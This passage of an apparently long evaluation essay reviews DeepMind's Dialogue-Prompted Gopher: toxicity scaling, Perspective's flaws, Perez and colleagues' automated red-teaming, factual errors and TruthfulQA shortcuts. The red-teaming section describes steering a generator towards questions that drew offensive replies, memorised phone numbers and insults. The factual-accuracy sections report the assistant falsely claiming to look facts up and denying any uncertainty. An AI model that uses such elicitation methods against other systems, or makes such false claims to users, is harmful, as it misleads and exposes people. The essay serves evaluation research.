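The change of input could matter a good deal. An unfinished insult nearly determines the next few words. A hateful question usually passes the turn to another speaker, who can respond with disapproval, a joke or a change of subject. The rise in toxicity with model size might therefore have been smaller on the questions even without the dialogue prompt. DeepMind could have checked by giving the bare questions to the unprompted models, but Rae and colleagues report no such test.

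The sampling setting probably matters less. The lower p in the dialogue set-up makes replies milder if abusive words are among the unlikely tokens, but makes an insult even more probable if it is already the most likely next word. DeepMind used the same setting for all model sizes within each experiment, so the setting could explain the different trends only if it affected large and small models differently. It might, because larger models tend to concentrate their probability on fewer tokens, but it is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

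The most serious gap is that DeepMind did not test a neutral dialogue prompt, which might be a transcript of the same length in which two strangers talk about films, with no description of their manners. If the larger models were still no more toxic than the smaller ones with this prompt, the conversational format would be sufficient and the words about respect would be unnecessary. If toxicity rose with size again, either the description or the courteous examples made the difference, and removing parts of the prompt in turn could show which. At 50,000 short replies per model, each run would have taken little compute compared with training Gopher.

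Another result in the paper fits DeepMind's explanation. When the models were given 20 labelled examples and tested on recognising toxic comments, Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The smaller models scored at or below 0.5. A model that can't tell rude text from polite text can hardly use a description of a polite assistant. But the result would fit just as well if the models were copying the tone of the examples.

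A single tendency could produce both curves. Rae and colleagues say that, in the unprompted models, more parameters seem to increase the ability to respond "like-for-like" to the input. In the first experiment the whole input was a fragment, often a toxic one. In the second it was about 800 tokens of courteous conversation followed by one question. A larger model that matches its context more closely would become more toxic in the first case and stay civil in the second, and the prompt's sentence about respect would have no special effect. This explanation is simpler because it requires no separate ability to follow instructions, but it is untested without a neutral prompt for comparison.

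### Anthropic's version of the experiment

Askell and colleagues ran their own toxicity test at Anthropic on 1,000 RTP prompts, with a different classifier. Rae and colleagues report that prompting kept toxicity from increasing with scale in that test too, and take this as evidence that the effect is reliable across language models and toxicity classifiers.

Anthropic's result makes several worries less pressing. Anthropic trained its own models on a different mix of text, so the effect is not specific to the Gopher family. It tested seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. The two largest, at 13 and 52 billion, fall in the wide gap between DeepMind's two largest models. Anthropic also used RTP itself instead of questions taken from it, so the switch to questions can't be the whole reason for DeepMind's flat curve.

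The prompts also differed. Anthropic's was about 4,600 words long and had no examples of the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous or standing up to bad behaviour. The models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, and Askell and colleagues attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt gives the assistant. So the effect probably doesn't depend on the four exchanges in DeepMind's prompt where the user doesn't get what he asked for. Two researchers wrote Anthropic's prompt before building any evaluations, so they probably didn't tune it to the toxicity test.

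The replication doesn't show why the prompt works. Anthropic's prompt also combines a conversational format with many examples of a pleasant assistant, and neither experiment used a neutral prompt, so they can't separate the effect of the format from that of the assistant's manners. In both, a long, civil dialogue in the context window stops the rise in toxicity, which is useful to know for anyone who only wants a better-behaved assistant.

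### How far to trust Perspective

Rae and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.97 for Perspective and call it a capable classifier, but they also warn that toxicity classifiers can give high scores to innocent mentions of particular groups. Later work has identified more problems. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective and compiled the problems with it.

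In Jigsaw's own early tests, a sentence in which a man says he is gay could score as toxic. Perspective also flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and misses implied hatred. The errors can be large outside English. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues note that outsiders can measure such disparities but not explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training comments. They also found that the labelling instructions differ from the public definition, which requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Labellers could call a comment toxic if it met either condition.

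Such a fixed bias would largely cancel out in comparisons between models of different sizes, since it would affect them all. But Perspective also has a bias that varies with the quality of the replies and would not cancel, because it scores each text in isolation. If a user asks whether some group of people is inferior and the assistant answers "Yes, I think so", the reply contains nothing rude. If the assistant instead answers that the question is racist and explains why, the reply contains several words that raise the score. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective does mislabel speech that argues against hatred. Larger models give replies that are more relevant to the question, so both errors probably become more common with size. The first error lowers the measured toxicity and the second raises it, and it is impossible to tell from the published figures which effect is larger.

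Averages of these scores are also hard to interpret. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half harmless, so a score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming half of all texts are. It is a poor measure of severity, and a text that scores 0.6 is not twice as toxic as one that scores 0.3. In DeepMind's plots, which show average scores and changes relative to the smallest model, the direction of a curve is therefore more believable than its height.

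Perspective processes only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit that caused trouble for other researchers. It probably did not matter here, because 100 tokens of English come to a little over 400 characters.

Perspective's scores have changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RTP with a later version in 2023, around 10,000 openings moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, a net drop of 49% in toxic openings. The same rescoring changed the order of 37 models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of language-model benchmarks.

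What counts as a "toxic opening" or the "most toxic band" in DeepMind's results therefore depends on when the team scored the text, and a toxicity figure from 2021 can't be compared with one from 2023. Comparisons between model sizes are more reliable, as long as the team scored all six models at about the same time. The comparison between the two experiments is reliable only if the team also scored those close together in time.

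As of October 2026, the service still runs. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says it will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw accepted requests for access only until February. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool because, it says, AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a separate tool has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, so researchers can still study the old scores. After that date, scoring replies from a new model will require another classifier.

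Switching to another classifier does not guarantee independence from Perspective either. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on comment datasets that Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, released for public competitions. Classifiers with a shared origin can agree because they make the same mistakes, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on agreement between classifiers in the Gopher and Anthropic experiments.

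### Questions written by a language model

DeepMind's researchers soon gave the assistant a harder test, the automated questioning mentioned earlier, which Perez and colleagues published in February 2022. They replaced Perspective, which had been inaccurate on this task because it does not see the conversation, with their own classifier. They made it by fine-tuning the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the Gopher family on a collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. The classifier judges a reply together with what came before, and it was right 84.5% of the time on that collection.

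In the basic version of the test, half a million generated questions drew 18,444 replies that the classifier labeled offensive, or 3.7%. Only 2.3% of the questions were offensive, and about five in six of the offensive replies followed questions that the classifier labeled harmless. By the paper's figures, however, roughly a quarter of the offensive questions drew an offensive reply, compared with about 3% of the harmless ones.

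The team then steered the question-writing model towards questions that had already drawn offensive replies. This raised the failure rate to between 7.7% and 42.3%, depending on the method. Questions that paid human adversaries had written for the earlier collection drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time. In the run that reached 42.3%, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", so the method mostly found the same weakness repeatedly. A user who asked the assistant about its day would see a much lower failure rate, and even the 3.7% applies only to the kind of small talk that the generator produced.

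The classifier's errors matter more when few replies are harmful. If it wrongly flagged just 2% of harmless replies, half a million replies would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms, over half of the 18,444 it flagged. Perez and colleagues don't give the actual false-alarm rate for these replies, and they recommend using a flawed classifier only to find candidates for people to check.

The researchers also found a bias in the classifier. In its training conversations, the provoking human always spoke first, so it had learned to treat first messages as more likely to be offensive. It rated the generated questions offensive 3.5 times as often as the replies. When they put a "Hello" before each question, so that the question was no longer the first message, that rate fell by the same factor.

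In its offensive replies, the assistant called users idiots and complained about being asked stupid questions. It told jokes mocking people with dyslexia, one of which occurs 546 times in Gopher's training text. It said it would like to spy on people and made sexual remarks to the user. More than a third of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies never occur in the human-written collection, so the automatic method found problems that the human adversaries had missed.

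Occasionally a reply, like the one on politics quoted earlier, mentioned a rule from the prompt and then broke it. Such replies are relevant to Rae and colleagues' explanation of the toxicity results, because the rule clearly influenced them without making them more polite. People who mention a rule in the training text presumably often go on to break it, so a rule in the context window can make a reply about breaking it more likely, as well as a reply that follows it.

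The test does not show whether the prompt helped, because Perez and colleagues tried only the largest model with the dialogue prompt and had no unprompted Gopher or smaller assistant to compare it with. The test also doesn't contradict the flat curve in DeepMind's earlier experiment, because a large model can be no more toxic than a small one and still be too toxic for an assistant.

The researchers also let the two copies of Gopher talk to each other for up to eight turns each, generating 4,000 conversations for each method. In conversations where the questioner tried to provoke the assistant, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The next turn was more likely to be offensive when more of the earlier turns had been. Perez and colleagues conclude that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies, and that a system should end such conversations as early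 as possible.

Selection may explain part of that pattern, since a conversation with several offensive turns is probably one in which the questioner had found an effective topic. But a real effect is also plausible, because after a few such exchanges the polite examples in the prompt compete with more recent, ruder ones. A test that asks only one question, as the RTP test does, can't detect this.

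A toxicity score also can't detect every harmful reply. Perez and colleagues found 1,709 replies from the assistant that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from Gopher's training data. When they had it answer 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 replies contained a phone number. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 appear in the training data, including about 200 helplines for things like suicide and poisoning, as well as some private mobile numbers. The assistant sometimes gave a helpline in the right context. At other times, in a friendly tone, it gave one for an unrelated problem or presented a hospital's number as its own.

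## Judging the factual answers

The dialogue prompt describes Gopher as an assistant that "always tells the truth", but DeepMind did not measure how often it did. Its paper gives no such figure for Gopher without the prompt either. Rae and colleagues scored 50,000 replies per model for toxicity, but for factual accuracy they only printed a few conversations with comments. They concluded, "Anecdotally, we find both successes and failures to be common", and reminded readers that the system is "still just a language model".

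The conversations in the appendix all come from open-ended chats between the assistant and one of the paper's authors, and the team picked them to illustrate good qualities and common failings. They can show that a failure happens but not how often. They also reflect one person's choice of questions, and someone who works on the model probably has a good idea of where it breaks.

### The same questions twice

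In the paper's main example, the user asks about cell biology. The assistant wrongly gives "prokaryotes" as the technical name for single-celled organisms. Yeasts and amoebae are also single-celled, but they are eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Most of the other answers are right. The assistant correctly classes humans as eukaryotes, gives *Escherichia coli* as a common gut bacterium, names a dangerous strain and links to the correct Wikipedia article. It had no access to the web, so it generated the address token by token like any other text. This was easier because a Wikipedia address ends in the article's title.

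Rae and colleagues comment that such a mixture can lead to subtle misinformation. Another error is subtle enough that their caption doesn't mention it. The assistant's first reply places the cell's DNA in the nucleus, but bacteria, the subject of most of the conversation, have no nucleus.

The appendix contains a conversation that nearly repeats the earlier one. This time the assistant correctly answers "unicellular organisms" and lists three dangerous strains in full, whereas the earlier reply broke off in the middle of a strain's name. However, it calls the question about gut bacteria "a bit of a trick question" and claims that "we don't really know", although biologists have studied gut bacteria closely. The author seems to have been following the earlier conversation as a script, since the user asks for an example of a prokaryote before anyone has mentioned the word.

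Both conversations open with the same message, so the differences presumably come from random token sampling, in the reply itself or in an earlier one. With one right answer in two attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 1% to 99%.

Two conversations about dinosaurs also share an opening message but differ even more. In one, the assistant says it is amazing that "we're descended from them". When the user questions this, it says that dinosaurs evolved into birds and that humans are descended from birds. The model was continuing text that already contained the false claim, which probably made it more likely to defend the claim than to correct it. In the other conversation, the assistant gives reasonable measurements for *Tyrannosaurus rex*, including a weight of up to 10 tons, but then says that this is about three times as heavy as a poodle. Two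 questions later, it says the average poodle weighs no more than 10 kilograms, which would make the dinosaur roughly a thousand times as heavy.

### Confident mistakes and a doubtful answer key

Rae and colleagues give another short conversation as an example of confident error. The user asks whether the assistant can "confidently" say who won the women's US Open in 2021, and it names Naomi Osaka. It then says that South America has no French-speaking countries and that e^(iπ) + 1 equals 2. When the user asks if it is uncertain about any of this, it says no. The paper lists the correct answers as Emma Raducanu, French Guiana and 0.

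Only the mathematical answer is clearly wrong. Since e^(iπ) is −1, the sum is 0, a result so famous that Gopher's training text must contain it many times.

The model could not have learned the answer to the tennis question. Raducanu won in September 2021, ten months after DeepMind finished collecting the training text. Osaka had won in September 2020, so the assistant named the most recent champion that the text could have included. A guess of Raducanu would have matched the key only by luck. The assistant should have said that it didn't know, or that its information stops in November 2020. The prompt contains no example of such a reply, and the word "confidently" in the question may have discouraged one.

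A strict marker would accept "No" to the question about South America, because French Guiana is an overseas department of France, not a country. In DeepMind's public announcement, however, Rae and colleagues describe the question as one about French-speaking "territories", and "No" would be false with that wording.

Gopher's denial of any uncertainty is a separate failure, and perhaps the most serious of the four. After three confident answers, another confident answer is a likely continuation, whatever probabilities the model gave to the earlier ones. Those probabilities contain some information about how reliable an answer is. Rae and colleagues found Gopher reasonably well calibrated, though slightly overconfident, on a multiple-choice reading exam for high-school pupils. Answers it gave a probability of 70%, for example, were right about 70% of the time. DeepMind could have read the probability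 of "Naomi" directly from the model, but the paper does not report it.

### Looking things up, and black holes

In the conversation about Prague, where the assistant offers to look up the history of the castle, it makes the same offer a few lines later about the first president. Both answers are partly wrong. The castle does date from about 880, and Charles IV did expand it in the fourteenth century. But the assistant also credits "Ferdinand V in the 16th century". The Ferdinand who ruled Bohemia then was Ferdinand I, and Ferdinand V reigned in the nineteenth. It names Václav Havel as the first president, which is right for the Czech Republic, and dates his election to 1990, which is wrong, because he became president of the new state in 1993. (In 1990 he was president of Czechoslovakia.)

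The caption includes a warning that the model "is not looking anything up" but does not mention the errors of fact. A marker who counted only correct facts would miss the false claim about a search. That claim matters because it gives the user a reason to trust the date more than a guess from memory.

In a conversation about general relativity, the assistant answers the first six questions well. It explains the Einstein field equation in a sentence, gives the Schwarzschild metric as a famous solution, and correctly says that the Kerr metric describes a spinning black hole and the Reissner–Nordström metric a charged one. The user then asks for 15 × 7, and the assistant answers 5. Rae and colleagues remark that the system can recall facts impressively yet fail simple questions. They had also seen Gopher do badly on a set of mathematics problems, and suspected that the tokenizer, the software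 that cuts text into tokens, represents numbers poorly.

The assistant also makes a physics error that the caption doesn't mention. It says that the Bardeen metric describes a black hole with both charge and spin, but that is the Kerr–Newman metric. The Bardeen metric describes a black hole without a singularity at its centre. Most readers would spot a mistake in 15 × 7, but probably only a specialist would notice this one. People who judge the assistant by chatting with it will therefore tend to overrate it on the subjects where they most need help.

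### Scores for the base model

DeepMind did measure factual accuracy without the dialogue prompt. One test was TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. A model trained to imitate human text might learn the same misconceptions. In Lin and colleagues' tests, people answered 94% of the questions truthfully. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt labelled "helpful", answered 58% truthfully, and they classed 42% of its answers as false but informative, the kind most likely to deceive. In most model families, larger models were less truthful.

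Those figures come from human judgements of written answers. DeepMind used a multiple-choice version called MC1, in which each question has 2 to 13 options and one is correct. Guessing at random would score 22.6%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three model sizes.

| Set-up | 1.4 billion parameters | 7.1 billion | 280 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the original test, options not shown | 22.5 | 25.3 | 27.3 |
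| DeepMind's prompt, options not shown | 20.4 | 21.5 | 25.3 |
| DeepMind's prompt, options shown | 21.7 | 23.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepMind's prompt, options shown, ten worked examples | 22.0 | 22.9 | 43.7 |

DeepMind's prompt here was the same line about "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" that opened the 57 exams. With this prompt and no examples, Gopher scored 25.3%, which is slightly above chance but barely distinguishable from it, since the standard error on 817 questions is about 1.5 percentage points. Adding ten examples raised the score by 14 points, but only for the largest model.

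Rae and colleagues were pleased to see scores rise with model size, the opposite of the trend in the original test. They suggest that a representative training set helped, and that GPT-3 did badly because Lin and colleagues had used it to pick hard questions. They also think the answers probably hadn't leaked into the training text, which is about a year older than the test.

The other main result is from FEVER, a fact-checking test made of claims based on Wikipedia, such as the false claim that the singer Damon Albarn's debut album came out in 2011 (it came out in 2014). Each claim is supported, refuted, or impossible to settle from Wikipedia. After 15 labelled examples and without consulting any evidence, Gopher told supported from refuted claims 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all three categories it reached 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Larger models were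 no better than a model of about a billion parameters at separating false claims from those that Wikipedia couldn't settle. Rae and colleagues conclude that language models do not reliably identify questions they lack the information to answer, which was also the problem with the tennis question.

Neither test measured the answers Dialogue-Prompted Gopher gives in conversation. In TruthfulQA, the model ranked answers that other people had written, and in its best run it was also given ten questions from the same test. In FEVER, the team fitted a logistic regression, a small statistical model, to the probabilities Gopher gave the labels instead of taking the most probable label. An assistant in conversation has no such extra step. Even a model that ranks a true statement above a false one may write the false one when a user asks an open question and its tokens are drawn at random.

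Tests of general knowledge come a little closer, because the model has to write an answer. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, Gopher scored 10.1% with no examples, 20.1% with one and 28.2% with 64. On TriviaQA it scored 57.2% with 64 examples, 14 points below GPT-3's best. Rae and colleagues generated the answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable answer, and used software to compare them with a list of accepted wordings. They report that this marked many correct answers wrong. For example, Gopher got no credit for answering that the Earth's axis takes 25,700 years to complete one cycle of its wobble, because the list had 26,000. Some of the gain from examples may therefore come from learning to phrase answers as the marking software expects.

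### A dialogue prompt on TruthfulQA

Anthropic came closest to testing whether a dialogue prompt makes a model more truthful. Askell and colleagues ran TruthfulQA's MC1 task on their seven models and found that their prompt, which they had written before TruthfulQA was available, slightly improved the largest models' scores.

They tested a version of each model that they had trained further to give, without the prompt, roughly the probabilities the original gave with it, rather than putting the prompt before each question. They call this context distillation. On many of their other tests it worked about as well as the prompt itself, so the result probably holds for prompting too, but strictly it applies only to the distilled models. The slight gain is a corrected figure, because an earlier version of the paper used a non-standard form of the test, an error that Lin and colleagues pointed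 out.

Askell and colleagues report in a footnote that prompting with examples from TruthfulQA improved scores much more than prompting with their 14 conversations did. They take this to mean that TruthfulQA is not "a difficult alignment challenge on its own". Gopher's rise from 29.5% to 43.7% is consistent with that interpretation.

The result also fits a less flattering explanation. Ten questions from the test show a model what kind of answer scores well, usually one that denies the premise or avoids the popular reply. A model could pick up that habit without becoming more truthful about anything else. DeepMind's dialogue prompt has plain questions with plain answers and, apart from the analogy about doctors, nothing resembling a trick question. If it has any effect on TruthfulQA, the effect is more likely to be the size Anthropic found for its own prompt.

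Anthropic's researchers also wrote about fifty comparisons to test honesty, each with a better and a worse reply. Their models scored higher on these than on the sets for helpfulness and harmlessness. Askell and colleagues found this "a bit ironic", since the same models did well at choosing the honest reply but certainly made things up when they wrote their own replies in conversation.

### Passing without the question

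In January 2025, TurnTrout's *Gaming TruthfulQA* showed that a simple decision tree, a short series of rules about the answer options, could score 79.6% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form with the question hidden. Gopher's best score, with the question shown, was 43.7%.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom had created the test, acknowledged the problem the same week in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. The test's creators had meant it for written answers, and had made many of the reference answers paraphrases of one another so that graders could recognise a falsehood in any wording. In the original MC1, researchers computed the probability of each answer separately. Later users listed all the options together, which lets a model do much better than chance by avoiding the paraphrases and choosing the odd one out. DeepMind's 29.5% and 43.7% both come from listing the options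 together.

All three questions that Rae and colleagues print have this weakness, because the correct answer is the odd one out. For the language of Austria, three of the four options amount to "Austrian" and the other is "German". For paid holidays, four of the five options are that Americans get longer ones than people in some other country, and the fifth is that they don't. For the smallest country of at least one square mile, three options begin with "The smallest country in the world" and the other begins with "Nauru". Gopher got the Austrian question wrong, so it was not consistently picking the odd one out, but ten examples may have taught it to do so more often. The paper does not include a run with ten examples and the options hidden, which would have helped to separate this trick from knowledge.

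Evans and colleagues replaced MC1 with a version that pairs each correct answer with one incorrect answer, so a model can no longer find the correct answer by picking the odd one out. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the answers alone still scored 83% on the new version, where guessing gives 50%. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) traces the problem to surface features. True answers tend to be slightly longer and more hedged, and its project page reports that 25% of them open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of false ones. The researchers kept 476 pairs in which six such features hardly distinguish true from false, with an AUC of 0.528.

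Length can also distort the scores in the other direction. Anthropic followed the official method and compared the total probability of each answer. Every extra token multiplies that total by another number below 1, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. If the true answers in MC1 were also longer, models would have scored lower for reasons unrelated to truth. Askell and colleagues found that the choice of scoring method greatly affected the scores, though not the trend with model size.

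A model that scores well with the question hidden is not always cheating. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose four options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it worked out that the question is probably about recycling. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that a high score from the options alone is therefore not enough to reject a test. This is a fair point about large models, since anyone who sees the four options about Austria can guess the question. It does not answer the criticism of TruthfulQA, because a decision tree and a classifier with six surface features contain no facts about Austria.

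### Testing "always tells the truth"

A sound test would have to run the assistant itself, with the dialogue prompt and p = 0.8, and collect several written replies to each question. It would need at least two comparisons. Running Gopher with only the turn labels would show whether the prompt improves accuracy at all. Running it with the full prompt minus the claim about telling the truth would show whether that claim has any effect. The claim might even do harm, since a character who "knows a lot" and always tells the truth has little reason to admit ignorance.

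People would have to mark the replies, or a second model could compare each one with a reference answer, the approach favoured in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Either way, someone has to decide in advance whether French Guiana counts as a country and whether 25,700 years is close enough to 26,000. If a reply makes several claims, each needs its own mark. The assistant's sentence about Prague Castle gives the correct founding date but the wrong king, and a single mark would hide one or the other.

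The test should include some questions whose answers Gopher could not have learned, such as who won a tournament in 2021, and any name it gives for those should count as wrong, even the right one. On the rest, "I don't know" has to score higher than a false answer. Suppose one assistant answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers 70, gets 55 right and declines the others. If only correct answers count, the first wins 60 to 55. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the second wins 40 to 20, and a user who can't check the answers would be better off with it.

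Judging the answers also requires separating ignorance from dishonesty. Askell and colleagues say a major weakness of their honesty test is that it ignores how much the model knows. For Gopher, one could put each question to the base model many times with a few worked examples. If it nearly always gave 0 for e^(iπ) + 1 in that setting but 2 in conversation, the conversational setting would be the cause of the error. If it got the sum wrong in both, no prompt about truthfulness could be expected to help. Claims to have looked something up are simpler to mark, because the system had no search tool and every such claim was false.

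Multiple choice could still serve as an easy extra check. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends that the same writer or model produce the right and wrong options, and that test designers include contrast sets, pairs of questions in which a small change alters the correct answer. DeepMind's printed example could become one. Its answer is Nauru, but removing the condition about one square mile changes the answer to Vatican City, which is also among the options. A model that relied on the wording of the options would choose the same one both times and get at most one of the two questions right.

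The test would also need about 1,600 questions per version, by a standard calculation, to detect a difference of five percentage points between two versions of the prompt when accuracy is near 50%. It would need fewer if both versions got the same questions. DeepMind did have people judge correctness in 2022, for Dialogue-Prompted Chinchilla and for Sparrow, which could support its answers with quoted evidence from the web.

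## Prompting compared with fine-tuning on dialogue

DeepMind also tried the more conventional method, fine-tuning. The team trained Gopher further on conversations from the web to make Dialogue-Tuned Gopher, then asked people to choose between its replies and those of Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. "To our surprise", Rae and colleagues write, people showed no significant preference. The comparison was small and both models ran with the dialogue prompt, so it is weak evidence about how prompting and fine-tuning compare in general. Researchers have since run better tests on other models.

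### Finding conversations in web pages

The team searched its existing collection of web pages for passages laid out like an interview transcript, rather than commissioning new conversations. Its filter accepts only runs of at least six paragraphs in which two speakers' labels strictly alternate. A third speaker breaks the run, as does an answer that continues into a second, unlabelled paragraph. The filter therefore favours single-paragraph answers, like those in the dialogue prompt.

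Rae and colleagues say the dialogue is high quality but don't report measuring this. Their filter checks only layout, so it would accept a celebrity interview, a comedy sketch or a cross-examination, whether or not the answers were true or polite.

DeepMind then trained Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of this material. That is under 2% of its original training, but more than six million times the length of the dialogue prompt.

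### Two replies at every turn

At each turn of a conversation, participants saw one reply from each model and picked the one they preferred. Whichever they picked, the conversation always continued with the same model's reply, according to a setting that the researchers call the move selector.

It matters which model's reply stays in the conversation, because both models then continue from it. If the prompted model's replies always stay, that model continues its own writing, while the fine-tuned model continues another model's. Rae and colleagues thought this would in theory favour the prompted model, so they also ran the comparison with the fine-tuned model's replies staying.

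Participants preferred the fine-tuned model at a rate of 0.50 ± 0.04 when the prompted model's replies stayed in the conversation, and 0.49 ± 0.04 when the fine-tuned model's replies did. If continuing its own text helped a model, the second rate should have been higher. It was slightly lower, by much less than the margin of error.

### What 1,400 ratings can detect

The main text of the paper gives the result as "(50 ± 0.04)%", which must be a misprint. A margin of 0.04 percentage points would require about six million ratings, but DeepMind collected only 1,400. The fractions in the appendix show that the margin is four percentage points.

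If the team divided the ratings evenly, each setting had 700. The standard error of a preference near 50% is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 700), or about 0.019, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 3.7 points. If people really prefer one model by 54% to 46%, an experiment with 700 ratings would fail to detect the difference about 44% of the time. Pooling the two settings narrows the margin to 2.6 points.

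The true uncertainty is probably larger, because these calculations treat every rating as independent. Ratings from one conversation share a participant and a topic, and Rae and colleagues don't report how many participants or conversations there were. Participants also had to pick a reply even if the two were nearly the same. If half the pairs were so alike that people chose at random, a preference of 58 to 42 on the other half would appear as 54 to 46 overall.

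The ratings make a large preference for either model, such as 60 to 40, very unlikely. But they measure only preference, and the paper reports no toxicity or accuracy results for Dialogue-Tuned Gopher.

### Why the models tied

DeepMind compared Dialogue-Prompted Gopher with Dialogue-Tuned Gopher, which used the same prompt plus extra training. The prompt already established the turn format, the short answers and the polite manner, which left the training little to add. A more informative test would have run Dialogue-Tuned Gopher without the prompt. If it had still tied with the prompted model, fine-tuning would have had the practical benefit of freeing 800 tokens of the context window.

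The extra data also resembled text Gopher had already been trained on, because it came from the web collection that had supplied 48% of Gopher's training tokens. That training used roughly 144 billion of the collection's 506 billion tokens, so many of the individual conversations were presumably new to the model.

The biggest problem is probably that nobody wrote or rated the fine-tuning dialogue to show how a good assistant behaves. People in interviews have personal histories and political opinions, and they rarely ask the interviewer to rephrase a question. Training on their answers could make Gopher more fluent in conversation but less like the character in the prompt. The two effects might cancel out, though the ratings aren't enough to tell whether they did.

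Rae and colleagues call the tie "an interesting initial result" and ask for more rigorous comparisons. Most of those came only after outsiders could download strong models both with and without assistant training.

### Chatting with the unmodified Llama 2

Meta released such a pair in 2023. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, gave the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 a different prompt for each question. A program searched 9,716 questions answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for those most similar to the user's question and placed about nine of them, with their answers, before it. GPT-4 compared the model's replies with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI assistant, on 300 test questions, with five replies to each.

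The base model won 11.4% of these comparisons when it was given only the question and 78.4% when it was also given the examples. Llama 2 Chat, the version of the same size that Meta had trained with what Han estimates were nearly three million human judgements, won 84.1%. The gap was wider against the stronger June 2023 version of ChatGPT. The prompted model beat or equalled it 38% of the time, and Llama 2 Chat did so 58% of the time.

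Choosing relevant examples mattered, since random ones from the same set gave a win rate of only 62.9%. DeepMind's prompt is the same for every question, so it can't adapt this way. The prompted model was also inconsistent. When a user asked for a brutal insult with swearing, it declined in some samples and abused the user in others. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the example answers, so the method relied on assistant training that another developer had already done.

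### Three fixed examples

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went back to a fixed prompt, called URIAL. It contains a description of the assistant and three questions with carefully styled answers, and at 1,011 tokens it is only a little longer than DeepMind's. One answer shows how to respond to a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored replies to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 4.74, slightly above Llama 2 Chat's 4.67. At 7 billion parameters, the chat version scored higher, 4.47 to 4.33.

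Lin and colleagues also examined what assistant training changes. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat write replies and checked how the base model ranked each token. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However" and "Remember". They conclude that assistant training is largely superficial.

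This probably underrates the remaining 8%. At every position the base model was continuing the chat model's words, and a few tokens can determine the rest of a reply. For example, a refusal follows naturally from an opening apology. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the base model Qwen3-14B solved 52% of a set of maths problems with four worked examples in the prompt. Starting its answer with "Alright," raised this to 83%. A similar cue added only 1.6 points to the score of Olmo Instruct, a trained assistant, presumably because its training had already taught it how to start.

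In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) split URIAL into its parts and tested them on base Llama 2 models, using GPT-4o to score replies to 200 requests on a scale of 1 to 5. DeepMind's prompt was never tested this way.

| Contents of the prompt | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request only | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| Labels for request and answer | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
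| Labels and description | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Examples only | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Labels, description and examples | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. The smallest model with examples scored higher than the largest without them. The description mainly improved safety in the smaller models. Adding it to the examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00, while the 70-billion-parameter model already scored 4.99 with examples alone. If Gopher behaved like Llama 2, its 13 exchanges contributed far more than the preamble.

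### Where training pulls ahead

These near-ties came from Llama 2 and tests made mostly of single questions. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared base models using URIAL with the developers' own trained versions on MT-Bench. In this test, a user asks a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

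| Model | First answer, prompted | First answer, trained | Follow-up, prompted | Follow-up, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted models' first answers hardly improved from Llama 2 to GPT-4, while the trained versions improved a great deal. So the prompt may have succeeded in 2023 partly because Llama 2 Chat was weak. The sampling settings also explain part of its apparent success. With no randomness and a penalty on repetition, the base model Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

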